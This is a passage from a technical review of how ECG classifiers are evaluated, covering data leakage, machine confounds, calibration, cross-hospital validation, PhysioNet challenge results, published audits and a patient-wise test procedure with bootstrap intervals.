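If the database lists the machine for every recording, the researcher can select recordings so that each machine's share is the same in every class. In the example of 2,000 people, only 50 ill people were recorded on machine B and only 50 healthy people on machine A. Keeping 50 people from each of the four combinations of class and machine discards nine-tenths of the data, and the machine-only program scores 50% on the remaining 200 people.

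Weighting keeps everyone, but counts each of the 100 people in the rare combinations as 10 people and each of the other 1,900 as about 0.53. This makes the result less precise, about as reliable as one from 380 equally weighted people. Results on a test set weighted this way also depend heavily on a few unusual patients.

Neither method works when a combination of class and machine is missing. The heart failure studies include no healthy people from the heart failure database, so there are none to give more weight to. The same applies to the Mendeley images if each class has its own settings. The only remedy is to record new people from both classes on the same equipment.

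Another option is to delete the part of a pretrained network's output that identifies the machine. When Mussabayeva and colleagues did this for ECGFounder, the extra loss fell by 91% and the AUC fell by only 0.004. The same step lowered CLEF-Small's AUC by 0.039, because the deleted part also contained information about the diagnosis.

### What heat maps can and can't find

A heat map colours each part of an ECG by how much it contributed to the network's answer. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, tested methods based on this idea by planting a shortcut in PTB-XL. They added static noise to the first second of one lead, only in some of the recordings from patients with an enlarged left ventricle. The methods found the noise, but the network's use of it did not always stand out as unusual, so the researchers had to examine its common strategies as well as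 its odd ones.

That was a favourable case because the noise was always in the same place. Pahde and colleagues note that grouping heat maps by similarity works for clues with a fixed location but less well for diffuse ones, such as a slight shift in brightness between two scanners. A person also has to judge whether an odd pattern is a fault or a rare but valid sign of disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) adds that networks can use clues in medical images that people can't see at all.

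A filter setting is a diffuse clue of this kind. It affects the sharp peaks most, so a network that had learned to tell a 100 Hz filter from a 25 Hz one could produce a heat map that highlights the QRS complex. A cardiologist would look there too, and might take the heat map as evidence that the network had learned medically relevant features.

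## Accuracy at a new hospital

Even a classifier that uses no shortcut can do well in a patient-wise test and much worse at another hospital, because the patients, ECG machines, disease frequencies and doctors' labelling habits differ.

### What changes from one hospital to the next

*ADAPTOOD* (2026), a study of how to adapt ECG models to new data, sorts changes in the data by the part they affect. A population shift changes which ECGs appear, for example because the patients are older. A label shift changes how common each diagnosis is. A sensor shift changes how a given diagnosis looks in the trace, because different equipment recorded it. Medical practice also changes over the years, and a heart under exercise or surgery produces a different trace than it does at rest.

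These differences can be large. In the five sources that Leinonen and colleagues pooled, 38% of the Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo recordings are labeled with sinus bradycardia (a slow but otherwise ordinary rhythm), compared with 3% of the German ones. Left axis deviation, in which the electrical wave through the ventricles points in an unusual direction, is labeled on 24% of the German recordings and 0.6% of those from Shandong. The people or software in the two places probably apply the label differently, since the Shandong patients' younger age can hardly explain a forty-fold difference.

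Reyna, Sadr and colleagues, in *Issues in the automated classification of multilead ECGs*, report similar gaps in the data for PhysioNet's 2021 challenge. In the recordings from a hospital in Georgia in the United States, 13% are labelled with a prolonged QT interval, meaning that the ventricles take too long to recover, compared with 0.5% in PTB-XL. Software produced some of the labels in these archives, single cardiologists checked others, and panels decided the rest. The organisers did not correct for these differences. *Leveraging ECG foundation models in critical care* reports that the pooled archive also contains clear labelling errors.

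Zhao, Murphy and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of an adaptive lead weighted ResNet for multiclass classification*, checked how reliable the left axis deviation label is in the data for the 2020 challenge. This label should be easy to apply because it follows from a measured angle. They showed two clinicians 100 ECGs on which their network and the label disagreed, half of them false alarms and half misses. The clinicians agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Among the ECGs each clinician was sure about, one sided with the network over the label in 47 of 87 cases, and the other in 53 of 91.

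All 100 were apparent errors by the network, so the share of wrong labels in the whole collection must be much lower. But around half of the network's apparent errors on this diagnosis may not have been errors. One cause Zhao and colleagues suggest is that British textbooks require a downward QRS complex in lead II for this diagnosis and some Chinese ones don't. A network that has learned one country's definition will appear to make errors in the other, even if it reads the trace correctly.

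### Ranking, thresholds and calibration

A hospital needs a suitable alarm threshold to act on a classifier's scores. If doctors read the scores as probabilities, the classifier must also be calibrated. For example, about 30 of every 100 patients with a score of 30% should have the disease. If a different amplifier at a new hospital lowered every score by the same amount, the patients' ranking, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same, but the old threshold would miss cases it used to catch.

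*A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Ozek, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that detects a weak left ventricle, one that pumps out 40% or less of its blood at each beat. The team tested it on 4,092 patients from three clinical sites that had supplied no training data. The network ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.878, but its probabilities were too high. The average predicted risk was 28.4%, while only 8.72% of the patients had the condition.

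The network's Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), was 0.121. Lower is better, and ignoring the ECG and giving everyone the same 8.72% risk would score 0.080, so the network's probabilities were less accurate than that constant prediction.

The cause was the training and not the change of site. The team had oversampled and upweighted the rare class, which makes a network behave as if the disease were common. They repaired it with Platt scaling, which adjusts the log-odds of each prediction p with two numbers:

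log-odds(new p) = a × log-odds(p) + b

They fitted a and b on patients from the training sites and applied them to the outside patients. The average predicted risk fell to 8.6% and the Brier score to 0.061. The AUC stayed the same, because a formula like this can't change how patients rank by predicted risk when a is above zero. The alarm threshold of 45% on the old scale corresponds to a real risk of roughly 10%, and the program flagged the same people as before.

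At those three sites, 29.1% of the alarms were right, and the share would be lower where the condition is rarer. Ozek and colleagues put its frequency in the general population at 3% to 6%. At 3%, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about 12% of the alarms would be right. The false-alarm rate also rises with age. The network wrongly flagged 11% of the unaffected patients under 60 and 28% of those over 75, so a hospital with older patients will see more false alarms.

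Models with similar AUCs can raise alarms at different rates on new data. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), two networks learned to detect atrial fibrillation from the six limb leads of PTB-XL and were tested on 84,334 windows from the long recordings of the MIT-BIH Atrial Fibrillation Database. Their AUCs were 0.952 and 0.932, but one labelled 34.1% of the windows as fibrillation and the other 22.9%.

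Whether a classifier appears to improve or get worse at a new hospital can depend on the measure. In *Contrastive Learning for Multi Label ECG Classification* (2026), a classifier's share of wrong yes-or-no decisions fell from 6.8% to 5.4% at a second medical institution, but its F1 score over all the labels also fell, from 0.503 to 0.484. No recording from the second institution is labeled with left atrial enlargement, but the classifier reported it in 8.9% of them. Either those patients did not have it or the doctors there don't write it down, and the score is the same in both cases.

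The repair depends on whether the threshold, the calibration or the ranking has failed. A hospital can reset the threshold or refit two calibration parameters on its own patients' data without retraining the network. If the network's ranking of patients has become less accurate, the network probably needs new training data.

### Cross-validation inside and between sources

Leinonen and colleagues measured how much cross-validation overstates a model's performance at a source absent from its training data. Their dataset had 103,438 ECGs and 17 labels (16 diagnoses and normal sinus rhythm), and they trained four types of model. Two were neural networks based on designs that did well in PhysioNet's 2020 challenge. One was a residual network, a convolutional network with connections that carry a layer's input past it, which followed Zhao's design. The other was a transformer, which relates every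 part of the trace to every other part, and it followed the winning entry. The remaining two models, logistic regression and XGBoost (a large set of decision trees), used 20 measurements from lead II plus age and sex.

In the first experiment they trained on one source, estimated the AUC with five-fold cross-validation, and then tested the model on each of the other four sources. The error is the cross-validated AUC minus the AUC at the outside source, so a positive number means the estimate was too high. The table gives the average error for macro-AUC, the mean AUC across the labels.

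| Training source | ECGs | Residual network | Transformer | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo (China) | 43,814 | 0.043 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.104 |
| Shandong (China) | 23,274 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.085 | 0.077 |
| PTB and PTB-XL (Germany) | 21,348 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.083 |
| Georgia (United States) | 8,892 | 0.013 | 0.001 | −0.008 | 0.040 |
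| CPSC (11 Chinese hospitals) | 6,110 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.036 |

Nineteen of the twenty averages are too optimistic. Using a larger source did not ensure a smaller error. The largest source produced the largest errors for two of the models, and the Georgia data, with fewer than 9,000 ECGs, produced the smallest for three. A small error means only that the estimate was close to the model's actual performance, which may still be poor.

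The errors were larger, between 0.038 and 0.238, for micro-AUC, which pools the predictions for all labels and ranks them together. A model trained where bradycardia is common gives it high scores at every hospital. Where bradycardia is rare, these scores lower the micro-AUC, even if the model still ranks patients correctly for each diagnosis. Part of the loss at a new source therefore probably comes from a changed mix of labels, which is easier to correct than a loss of ranking ability.

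The second experiment is closer to current practice, where researchers pool several public sources. Leinonen and colleagues set aside one of five sources as the "new hospital" and used the other four to estimate performance in two ways. Ordinary four-fold cross-validation mixes the four sources and splits them at random. Leave-source-out cross-validation trains on three sources and tests on the fourth, rotating through all four. They then trained on all four sources and tested on the one they had set aside, repeating the whole procedure with each of the five as the new hospital. The table gives the errors in macro-AUC.

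| Model | Four-fold, average error | Four-fold, standard deviation | Leave-source-out, average error | Leave-source-out, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 0.112 | 0.113 | −0.006 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | 0.026 | −0.030 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.0005 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.004 | 0.026 |

Ordinary cross-validation overestimated every model's performance because its test folds share the peculiarities of the training sources. Scores were nearly identical across its four folds but varied widely across the leave-source-out folds, so agreement between folds again did not show that the estimate was reliable.

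The −0.006 is the average of five errors, some well above zero and some well below, which cancel. It does not mean that leave-source-out cross-validation came within 0.006 of the truth. The standard deviation of 0.137 describes how far off a single estimate tends to be, and a researcher with one model and one set of hospitals has only a single estimate. If that estimate is an AUC of 0.85, an AUC anywhere from 0.71 to 0.99 at the next hospital would not be unusual, and that range includes both poor and useful tests.

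Five errors are also too few to estimate their average precisely. The residual network's average error of −0.006 has a margin of error of about ±0.17, so the evidence that the method is unbiased comes mainly from the other three models. One large error may account for much of the spread. For example, four errors of 0.06 and one of 0.31 would give about the same average and standard deviation as the 0.112 and 0.113 of ordinary cross-validation.

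When the average error and the spread are combined into one typical error, leave-source-out validation has a much smaller error than ordinary cross-validation for XGBoost (0.026 against 0.076) but almost the same error for the transformer (0.045 against 0.048). It can also be too pessimistic, because it tests models trained on one source fewer than the final model. With only two or three hospitals, leaving one out removes much of the variety in the training data. Leinonen and colleagues still prefer it for clinical models because they would rather underestimate accuracy than overestimate it. They accept ordinary cross-validation when the model will be used only in the hospitals that supplied the data. About 71% of their ECGs come from China, so the held-out source was often another hospital in a country already represented in the training data.

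### The hidden hospitals of the PhysioNet challenges

The 2020 challenge tested dozens of teams on the same problem. Perez Alday, Gu and colleagues report in *Classification of 12-lead ECGs* that the organisers collected 66,361 ECGs and released 43,101 for training. Teams submitted code, which the organisers trained and ran. During the competition, each team could score its entries on a hidden validation set of 6,630 ECGs from CPSC and the Georgia hospital, both of which had also supplied training data. After the deadline, the organisers used a test set with another 6,630 ECGs from those two sources and 10,000 from an American institution that they did not name.

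A perfect program would score 1 and one that always answered "normal" would score 0, with partial credit for mistaking one diagnosis for another that leads to similar treatment. On average, scores dropped by 47% from the hidden CPSC recordings to the hidden Georgia ones, and by another 57% from Georgia to the unnamed institution, leaving the average team with less than a quarter of its CPSC score.

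Zhao and colleagues' network, which came second, scored 0.684 in cross-validation and 0.672 on the hidden validation set. Testing on hidden patients from familiar hospitals therefore did not predict its drop to 0.520 on the full test. Two-fifths of the full test came from those hospitals, so the score at the unnamed institution was probably nearer 0.4. *Potential of Rule-Based Methods and Deep Learning Architectures for ECG Diagnostics* describes an entry that came twelfth of 41 and whose score fell from 0.426 to 0.298.

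The organisers had matched the training, validation and test data as closely as they could for age, sex and diagnosis, so differences in age and sex are an unlikely explanation. The unnamed institution's recordings had 300 measurements per second, while most of the training data had 500, and its labelling habits are unknown. Zhao and colleagues also blame the unequal sizes of the public sources. PTB-XL alone made up half the training data, so a network could do well by fitting the recordings and labelling habits of one German archive.

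Zhao and colleagues compared the leading entries and found that the one that did best on the hidden test had the lowest scores for individual diagnoses on the validation set. Choosing a model by its scores on familiar data can therefore mislead. The winning entry combined a network with hand-chosen measurements, which they think made it more robust.

In 2021 the organisers added a second unseen source, the University of Michigan, so that 82% of the test recordings came from places no team had trained on. That year they wanted to find out whether a program needs all twelve leads. According to Reyna and colleagues, the number of leads affected scores less than the choice of test database. *Automatic ECG classification and label quality in training data* describes a program that scored 0.52 and came fifth of 39. A version improved afterwards scored 0.62 with twelve leads and 0.59 with two. That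 drop of 0.03 is smaller than the 0.15 the 2020 runner-up lost in moving from familiar to mostly unfamiliar data.

### A ventricular beat detector outside MIT-BIH

These challenges used whole twelve-lead recordings. In *Beyond MIT-BIH* (2026), Nicolson, Lunelli and colleagues at the Medical University of Innsbruck tested a modern single-beat classifier on data from outside the MIT-BIH database. They started from xECG, a large pretrained network introduced in *BenchECG and xECG* (2025). They fine-tuned it on MIT-BIH, with different patients for training and testing, and on INCART, a collection of half-hour recordings from St Petersburg.

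On MIT-BIH the classifier's F1 score for ventricular (V) beats was 0.973, so its precision was at least about 95%. It was then used to decide whether whole hospital recordings contained a ventricular ectopic beat.

| Test data | Recordings | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC 2018 | 6,871 | 0.930 | 0.501 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | 706,073 | 0.826 | 0.648 |

On CPSC, half of the recordings it flagged had no such beat according to their labels. Most of these false alarms came from people with right bundle branch block, atrial fibrillation or premature atrial beats. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, 52.5% of the false alarms involved a conduction defect and 25.8% involved atrial fibrillation.

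The pattern makes medical sense because a V beat stands out by its wide QRS complex, and other conditions can produce wide complexes too. A conduction defect widens every beat. In atrial fibrillation, and after a premature atrial beat, an early impulse can reach ventricles that have only partly recovered, which can also produce a wide QRS complex. The MIT-BIH database contains little data for training a classifier to tell these apart, because so few people in it have each condition.

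Some of the fall from 0.973 comes from the change of task. The MIT-BIH figure is calculated per beat, and the outside figures are calculated per recording. A ten-second recording holds about twelve beats, and one wrong beat is enough to flag it. A classifier that mislabelled 1% of other beats as V, independently of each other, would flag about 11% of the recordings with no V beats. The outside labels also describe whole recordings, so if a doctor left out a single ectopic beat, a correct detection counts as a false alarm. These differences don't make the alarms more useful to a clinic that reads recordings, or explain why the alarms cluster in people with particular heart conditions.

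Nicolson and colleagues found a separate fault in counting beats. Their first version read the trace in fixed windows and could count a beat twice if it straddled two windows. Merging neighbouring detections of the same class solves this at ordinary heart rates, but at fast rates neighbouring windows hold different beats, so merging deletes real ones. Above 120 beats per minute, the correlation between predicted and true beat counts was −0.42, so recordings with more beats tended to get lower counts. Training the network to locate R peaks at the same time raised the correlation to 0.776, and to 0.961 over all recordings, but did not reduce the false V alarms.

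*Arrhythmia detection in inter-patient ECG signals using entropy rate features* (2024) reports a much smaller drop. A convolutional network with added timing features was 98.73% accurate on three beat classes in MIT-BIH, with no patient in both the training and test sets, and 98.20% accurate on INCART. INCART is a real external test, but an easier one than the Innsbruck team's, because like MIT-BIH it consists of half-hour recordings with every beat labeled. It also covers only 32 people. Overall accuracy would stay high even if the network raised many false V alarms in one or two patients.

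### Models that kept their scores

Some models lose very little accuracy at a new hospital. *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction* (Elhussain, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) lists a model by Sangha's group, trained on 2.2 million ECG images, whose AUC was 0.990 internally and 0.970 externally. The share of patient pairs that this model ranked in the wrong order still tripled, from 1% to 3%. The two fibrillation detectors trained on PTB-XL had AUCs above 0.97 on CPSC and on Chapman-Shaoxing.

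Atrial fibrillation detectors probably stay accurate at new hospitals because irregular gaps between beats look the same on any machine. Sedha, Lipponen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Long-Term Ambulatory Electrocardiography*, tested a detector on 1,039 recordings of 24 to 48 hours from Kuopio University Hospital in Finland. It found fibrillation or flutter in all 142 recordings that contained either, and raised false alarms in 11 of the other 897. Nine of those 11 showed some other arrhythmia. Flutter with a regular pulse, which lacks the irregular gaps, accounted for all nine recordings in which the detector missed more than a tenth of the time in fibrillation or flutter.

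The team trained on 15,242 patients, using public collections from the United States, China and Italy and several types of recorder. But 4,346 of these patients came from the same Kuopio hospital as the test recordings, which were made between October 2021 and March 2022. The result is good evidence of accuracy on later patients in Kuopio, with their noise and other arrhythmias left in, but little evidence of accuracy at a different hospital.

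Ozek and colleagues tested the weak-ventricle detector at three new sites, where its AUC was 0.878, almost the same as the 0.880 at the seven training sites. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger change for the same condition. He's group trained a single-lead model at one Beijing hospital to detect 13 heart conditions, then tested it on patients at that hospital, on patients there from a different period, and on 16,621 patients at a hospital in Tianjin. The table gives the AUC for six of the conditions and the average over all 13.

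| Condition | Beijing | Beijing, different period | Tianjin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left ventricle | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.866 |
| Enlarged right atrium | 0.914 | 0.913 | 0.803 |
| Enlarged left ventricle | 0.868 | 0.838 | 0.698 |
| Leaking aortic valve | 0.928 | 0.807 | 0.639 |
| Narrowed mitral valve | 0.836 | 0.889 | 0.906 |
| Fluid around the heart | 0.728 | 0.691 | 0.832 |
| Average of 13 conditions | 0.839 | 0.814 | 0.766 |

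The two models scored nearly the same at detecting a weak left ventricle at new hospitals, 0.878 and 0.866, but their internal test scores differed. Ozek's internal test included patients from seven sites in three American health systems, so it better predicted performance at new hospitals. The comparison is rough because one model reads twelve leads and the other reads one, but it suggests that training on several sites may improve the accuracy estimate at least as much as it improves the model.

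Ozek and colleagues had two other advantages. Their label is a number measured by ultrasound, which leaves less room for local habits than the doctors' written reports He used. Their outside sites also resembled the training sites. Each belongs to one of the same three health systems, and the condition was almost equally common in both groups, at 8.71% and 8.72%. The test therefore didn't show how the model performs at a different disease frequency. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so there is no way to tell which of them kept the score up.

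### What one outside hospital can't settle

A test at one outside hospital covers only one of the many places where someone might use the classifier. Ozek's three sites had AUCs of 0.917, 0.873 and 0.836. Testing at only the first would have suggested that the model improves at a new hospital, while testing at only the last would have suggested that it loses 0.044. Testing at three hospitals is far better than testing at none, but it still gives only a loose forecast for the next one. If AUCs across hospitals follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth site runs from 0.67 to the maximum of 1.

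Data from another hospital can also be easier to classify than the data a model was trained on. In Leinonen's first experiment, models trained on the other sources did best on the Shandong recordings, sometimes better than in their own cross-validation. About 60% of the Shandong recordings are normal and 79% have a single label, which leaves fewer difficult combinations of labels. The model in He's study scored 0.10 higher on fluid around the heart when it was tested on data from Tianjin.

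For rare conditions, a Brier score is close to the share of patients who have the condition. Judging by He's Brier scores, Tianjin recorded fluid around the heart less than half as often as Beijing, and a leaking aortic valve almost four times as often. If Tianjin's doctors recorded only the larger collections of fluid but even the mildest valve leaks, the fluid would be easier to detect there and the leaks harder. This would produce changes like those in the table, with no change in the model. This explanation is only a guess, but it shows why a gain or loss at one outside hospital is hard to interpret on its own.

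*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) tries to separate these explanations. It uses a generative model to score how similar each outside patient is to the patients used to develop the original model, then compares results on only the similar ones. This matched comparison gave different results from the usual comparison of internal and external scores. Prediction error also rose as patients became less similar to the development patients. If most of a hospital's patients resemble the development patients, the internal score may be a better guide for that hospital than an external score from a very different site.

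Public datasets also become less useful as outside data as researchers reuse them. The CPSC 2018 recordings served as training data in both PhysioNet challenges and as a source in Leinonen's study. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* and Nicolson and colleagues used them as an external test, but *BenchECG and xECG* had already used them as a benchmark for the network that the Innsbruck team later fine-tuned. Any advantage from this would have made the Innsbruck result look better, so it cannot explain the poor precision, but it would be a reason to trust a good result less.

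A whole field overfits in the same way when everyone compares models on the same few datasets. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) scores eight pretrained models on shared benchmarks that include PTB-XL, MIMIC-IV-ECG and a Brazilian collection, CODE-15%. With two random leads, the top two models reached AUCs of 0.809 and 0.802 over all the PTB-XL labels, with overlapping confidence intervals. If developers copy whichever design wins by such a small margin, they gradually fit their designs to PTB-XL, even if no one trains on its test patients.

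Keeping a test set hidden slows overfitting to it. PhysioNet's organisers scored entries on the 2020 test set only after the deadline, and they never posted the 10,000 recordings from the unnamed institution. But they used the same recordings again in 2021, when teams could build on the designs that had won the year before. Ozek and colleagues used their external patients to measure how much each design choice helped. This doesn't undermine the result they report, but anyone who uses those measurements to design the next version will have tuned it on the external set.

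A hospital that wants to use a classifier therefore learns the most by testing it on its own patients. If the true recall is about 80%, measuring it to within ten percentage points takes about 60 patients with the disease, which means testing about 700 people at Ozek's frequency of 8.72%. Measuring it to within five points means testing about 2,800. The same patients are enough to refit a threshold, as long as the hospital refits it on some of them and measures the result on the rest.

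Local test results also go out of date. In He's study, the AUC for a leaking aortic valve fell from 0.928 to 0.807 between two periods at the same hospital, although the first figure is uncertain because it is based on few cases. A hospital that replaces its ECG machines or changes how its doctors record diagnoses needs to test the classifier again, as a new hospital would.

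## How common these errors are and how to evaluate without them

A published accuracy does not show how the researchers split their data, so finding out how common leakage is in a field requires reading the methods sections of many papers. Several teams have done this, mostly for medical data other than ECGs. Each had to decide how to count papers that don't describe the split.

### What the audits counted

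*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) covers 63 papers that used deep learning on EEG recordings to identify conditions such as epilepsy, Alzheimer's disease and depression. The papers came from Google Scholar and reference lists, so the sample is not random. Only 17 papers (27%) clearly kept each person's data in either the training set or the test set. Another 39 split the data by segment, three used both methods in different analyses, and four were unclear.

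Not all of the 39 are confirmed leaks. If a study cut recordings into segments and its description of the split did not mention people, the team counted it as a split by segment. Researchers who keep each person's data on one side of the split usually say so, so the rule is probably right for most papers, but some of the 39 may have split by person. The 39 also include studies that deliberately trained a separate model for each person.

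The same team rebuilt two published networks to measure how the split affects accuracy. One was trained to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. Its accuracy was 99.8% with a random split of segments and 53.0% on new people, about the same as guessing. The other was trained to detect seizures in recordings from 14 patients, and its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1%. The drop was smaller for seizures because each patient's data contained both classes, as ECG data do when the classes are heartbeat types.

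*Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy* (Lemoine, Neves Briard and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies that tried to diagnose epilepsy without looking for seizures or the typical spikes between them. Reported accuracies ranged from 64% to 100%. The studies had 54 participants on average, and the smallest had eight, four of them with epilepsy. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high or unclear in all 37, most often because of participant selection or data leakage. The rating covers many faults, so it doesn't show how many studies had leakage. In three studies, the original diagnosis was based on the EEG alone, so the classifier's input had also determined its label.

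For their survey of SMOTE, Intharah and colleagues audited 71 studies of resampling methods, nearly all of which propose a new method, and a random sample of papers that applied existing methods to practical problems, most often medical ones. They could read 110 of the applied papers in full. AI models coded them under written rules, and a second, blind pass matched the first on 96% of the values about safeguards.

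| Papers | Question | Sound | Not sound | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 EEG studies, Brookshire | Did each person stay on one side of the split? | 17 | 39, some of them inferred, and 3 that did both | 4 |
| 71 studies of resampling methods, Intharah | Did they resample only the training data? | 34 | At most 1 | 36 |
| 110 applied papers, Intharah | Did they resample only the training data? | 41 | 46 | 23 |

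The method papers and the applied papers differ greatly in the "Not sound" column, but half of the method papers don't report what they did. If the error were as common in those papers as in the applied papers that do report it, about 19 of the 36 would have it. It may well be less common, since resampling is the method papers' subject.

Choosing settings on the test data was more common in the method papers. In 35 of the 71, the researchers chose the reported configuration or the amount of resampling based on results on the evaluation data. Only nine tuned inside the training data. The share that tuned on evaluation data rose from 36% of studies published before 2010 to 54% of those published since 2021. One study compared the best of 294 configurations of its new method with plain SMOTE, which had two configurations. Of the 69 studies that propose a method, 68 report that it is the best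 overall, and the exception is the only study that registered its protocol in advance.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* compiled earlier reviews that found leakage in 17 scientific fields and counted 329 affected papers. The survey included only fields where leakage had already been found, so it shows that leakage occurs in many fields but not what share of papers has it.

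### The counts for ECG papers

Silva and colleagues examined 122 papers on heartbeat classifiers published between 2017 and 2024 and concluded that only a minority properly deal with constraints such as patient-wise splitting and limited hardware. They chose 100 of the papers for their citation counts and 22 because those papers tested classifiers for small devices, so the sample reflects influential papers rather than typical ones.

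For one small field, there is a count of how many studies split their data by patient. Nazareth, Jamileh and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for pulmonary hypertension*, reviewed seven studies that used ECGs to detect high pressure in the lung arteries. According to their table, six kept each patient's ECGs in either the training or the test data, and four tested at an outside hospital. The seventh used five-fold cross-validation on 525 ECGs from patients and 1,764 from controls, but does not report whether all ECGs from one patient stayed in the same fold, and the reviewers rated its risk of leakage as unclear.

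This record is much better than that of the EEG studies. The six careful studies had between about 24,000 and 300,000 patients, mostly from hospital archives with patient numbers, and the unclear one was the smallest. Leakage may be rarer in large hospital studies than in work on small public databases, but seven studies are too few to be sure.

Large studies have other weaknesses. Mrak, Naji and Dinevski (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm*, reviewed 19 studies that used ECGs with a normal rhythm to detect hidden atrial fibrillation or predict future atrial fibrillation. Eleven included external validation. The reviewers rated the overall risk of bias low in four studies, high in eight and unclear in seven. These ratings also cover the choice of patients and the number of cases. The reviewers note that the studies varied in how they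 reported using several ECGs from one patient.

### A procedure that keeps the test data out

The following steps apply to any ECG classifier that researchers want to use on new patients.

1. Write down the claim before touching the data. It should name the patients, the leads and the machines, and state whether the classifier will have any labelled beats from the person it is classifying.
2. Give every recording a patient number, and pass that number on to each beat, window or altered copy made from it. Some numbers need correcting by hand. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, merged two folders of a children's epilepsy database because both came from the same child, just as records 201 and 202 come from the same man.
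3. Search for duplicates, first with hashes and then by similarity. Delete the extra copies or put them under one patient number.
4. Split by patient. Count the patients in each class on each side as well as the beats, because a class that comes from one test patient can't give a useful score.
5. Fit every step that learns from data on the training patients only, and fit it again in each fold. This includes scaling, feature selection, SMOTE, generators and pretraining.
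6. Choose the design, the number of training passes and the alarm threshold in an inner loop of cross-validation, which also keeps patients apart.
7. Run the finished classifier once on the test patients, using only real beats in their natural proportions.
8. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling patients.
9. Test the same classifier at other hospitals. If the data come from several hospitals, leave-source-out cross-validation gives an early estimate, though a single estimate can be far off.

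In short pseudocode, the steps look like this:

```
give every recording a patient number
merge or delete duplicates

for each outer fold of patients:
    development = all patients outside this fold

    for each candidate setting:
        for each inner fold of the development patients:
            fit scaling, features and augmentation
                on the inner training patients
            train the network on them
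            score it on the unaltered inner validation patients

    best = setting with the highest average inner score
    threshold = best alarm threshold on the inner validation scores
    refit every step on all development patients, using best
    predict the patients in the outer fold once and save the answers

calculate the scores from the saved answers

repeat 2,000 times:
    draw patients at random, with replacement
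    recalculate the scores on the patients drawn
interval = the middle 95% of the recalculated scores
```

The outer loop runs only once if there is a single fixed test set. In full cross-validation, the inner loop may choose different settings in different outer folds. This is normal because the final score estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of settings, rather than how well one particular network works.

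Leaving out one person at a time requires many more training runs than using a single fixed test set. With 20 candidate settings and five inner folds, a fixed test set takes 101 runs, while leaving out each of the 43 people in the MIT-BIH database who have no paced beats takes 4,343. That is feasible for a network with about 52,000 weights but requires a lot of computation for a large pretrained one, so researchers with large models may have to compare fewer settings.

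Researchers can make step 5 easier by avoiding artificial beats altogether. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling for six kinds of classifier on 106 two-class tabular datasets. SMOTE improved the AUC in only 49.7% of the 636 comparisons, but it improved the G-mean, which combines the recalls of the two classes, in 83.5%. The recalls depend on the alarm threshold and the AUC does not, so SMOTE mostly acted like a change in threshold. It also worsened the Brier score in 470 comparisons. Adjusting the threshold in the inner loop changes the recalls in the same way, without adding anything that could leak. Raw ECG traces are not tabular data, so augmentation inside the training folds is still worth comparing with no augmentation.

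### Confidence intervals from patients

The usual confidence interval formula treats every beat as independent. Zhang and colleagues' network, for example, detected 78.8% of the 1,837 S beats in DS2, and the formula gives an interval of about 77% to 81%.

Resampling patients, a method called the bootstrap, gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty in recall. A program draws 22 recordings at random with replacement from the 22 in DS2, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates recall over all the beats in the drawn recordings, and repeats the process many times.

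Record 232, which holds three-quarters of the S beats, is missing from about 36% of these draws. The network found 95.6% of the S beats in that recording but only about 28% of those in the others. The 95% interval for its recall therefore runs from below 28% to around 90%, so the test provides very little information about how many S beats the network would find in another group of patients.

The same method can compare two classifiers. The program calculates both scores on each draw and records the difference, so an unusually difficult patient affects both scores. Zare did this for a network that used EEG to tell Alzheimer's disease from another form of dementia. The network scored 9.6 points of AUC higher than a simple classifier on 11,267 segments, but the segments came from only 59 people and the interval ran from −3.2 to 23.4. In a seizure test with 23 children, the same network scored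 5.4 points higher than the strongest simple classifier, with an interval from −0.4 to 11.2. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that the two classifiers are equally good.

These bootstrap intervals treat the trained network as fixed, so they leave out the variation that would come from training on other patients or from different starting weights. They also can't represent patients unlike those in the sample, and with about 20 patients they tend to be somewhat too narrow. In DS2, 93% of F beats come from one man, so for these beats it is better to report the count for each patient and no interval.

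### Running the procedure on the MIT-BIH database

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a network can sort new patients' heartbeats into classes N, S, V and F without any data from those patients in advance. Silva and colleagues note that the American standard excludes recordings from people with pacemakers and stretches of ventricular flutter and fibrillation, so the claim can't cover these. The remaining 44 recordings come from 43 people. The researcher drops record 202 because it comes from the same person as record 201, which is already in DS1.

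| Stage | DS1 (22 people) | DS2 without record 202 (21 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Cut out the beats, apply a fixed filter and fit the scaling | Apply the same cutting, filter and scaling |
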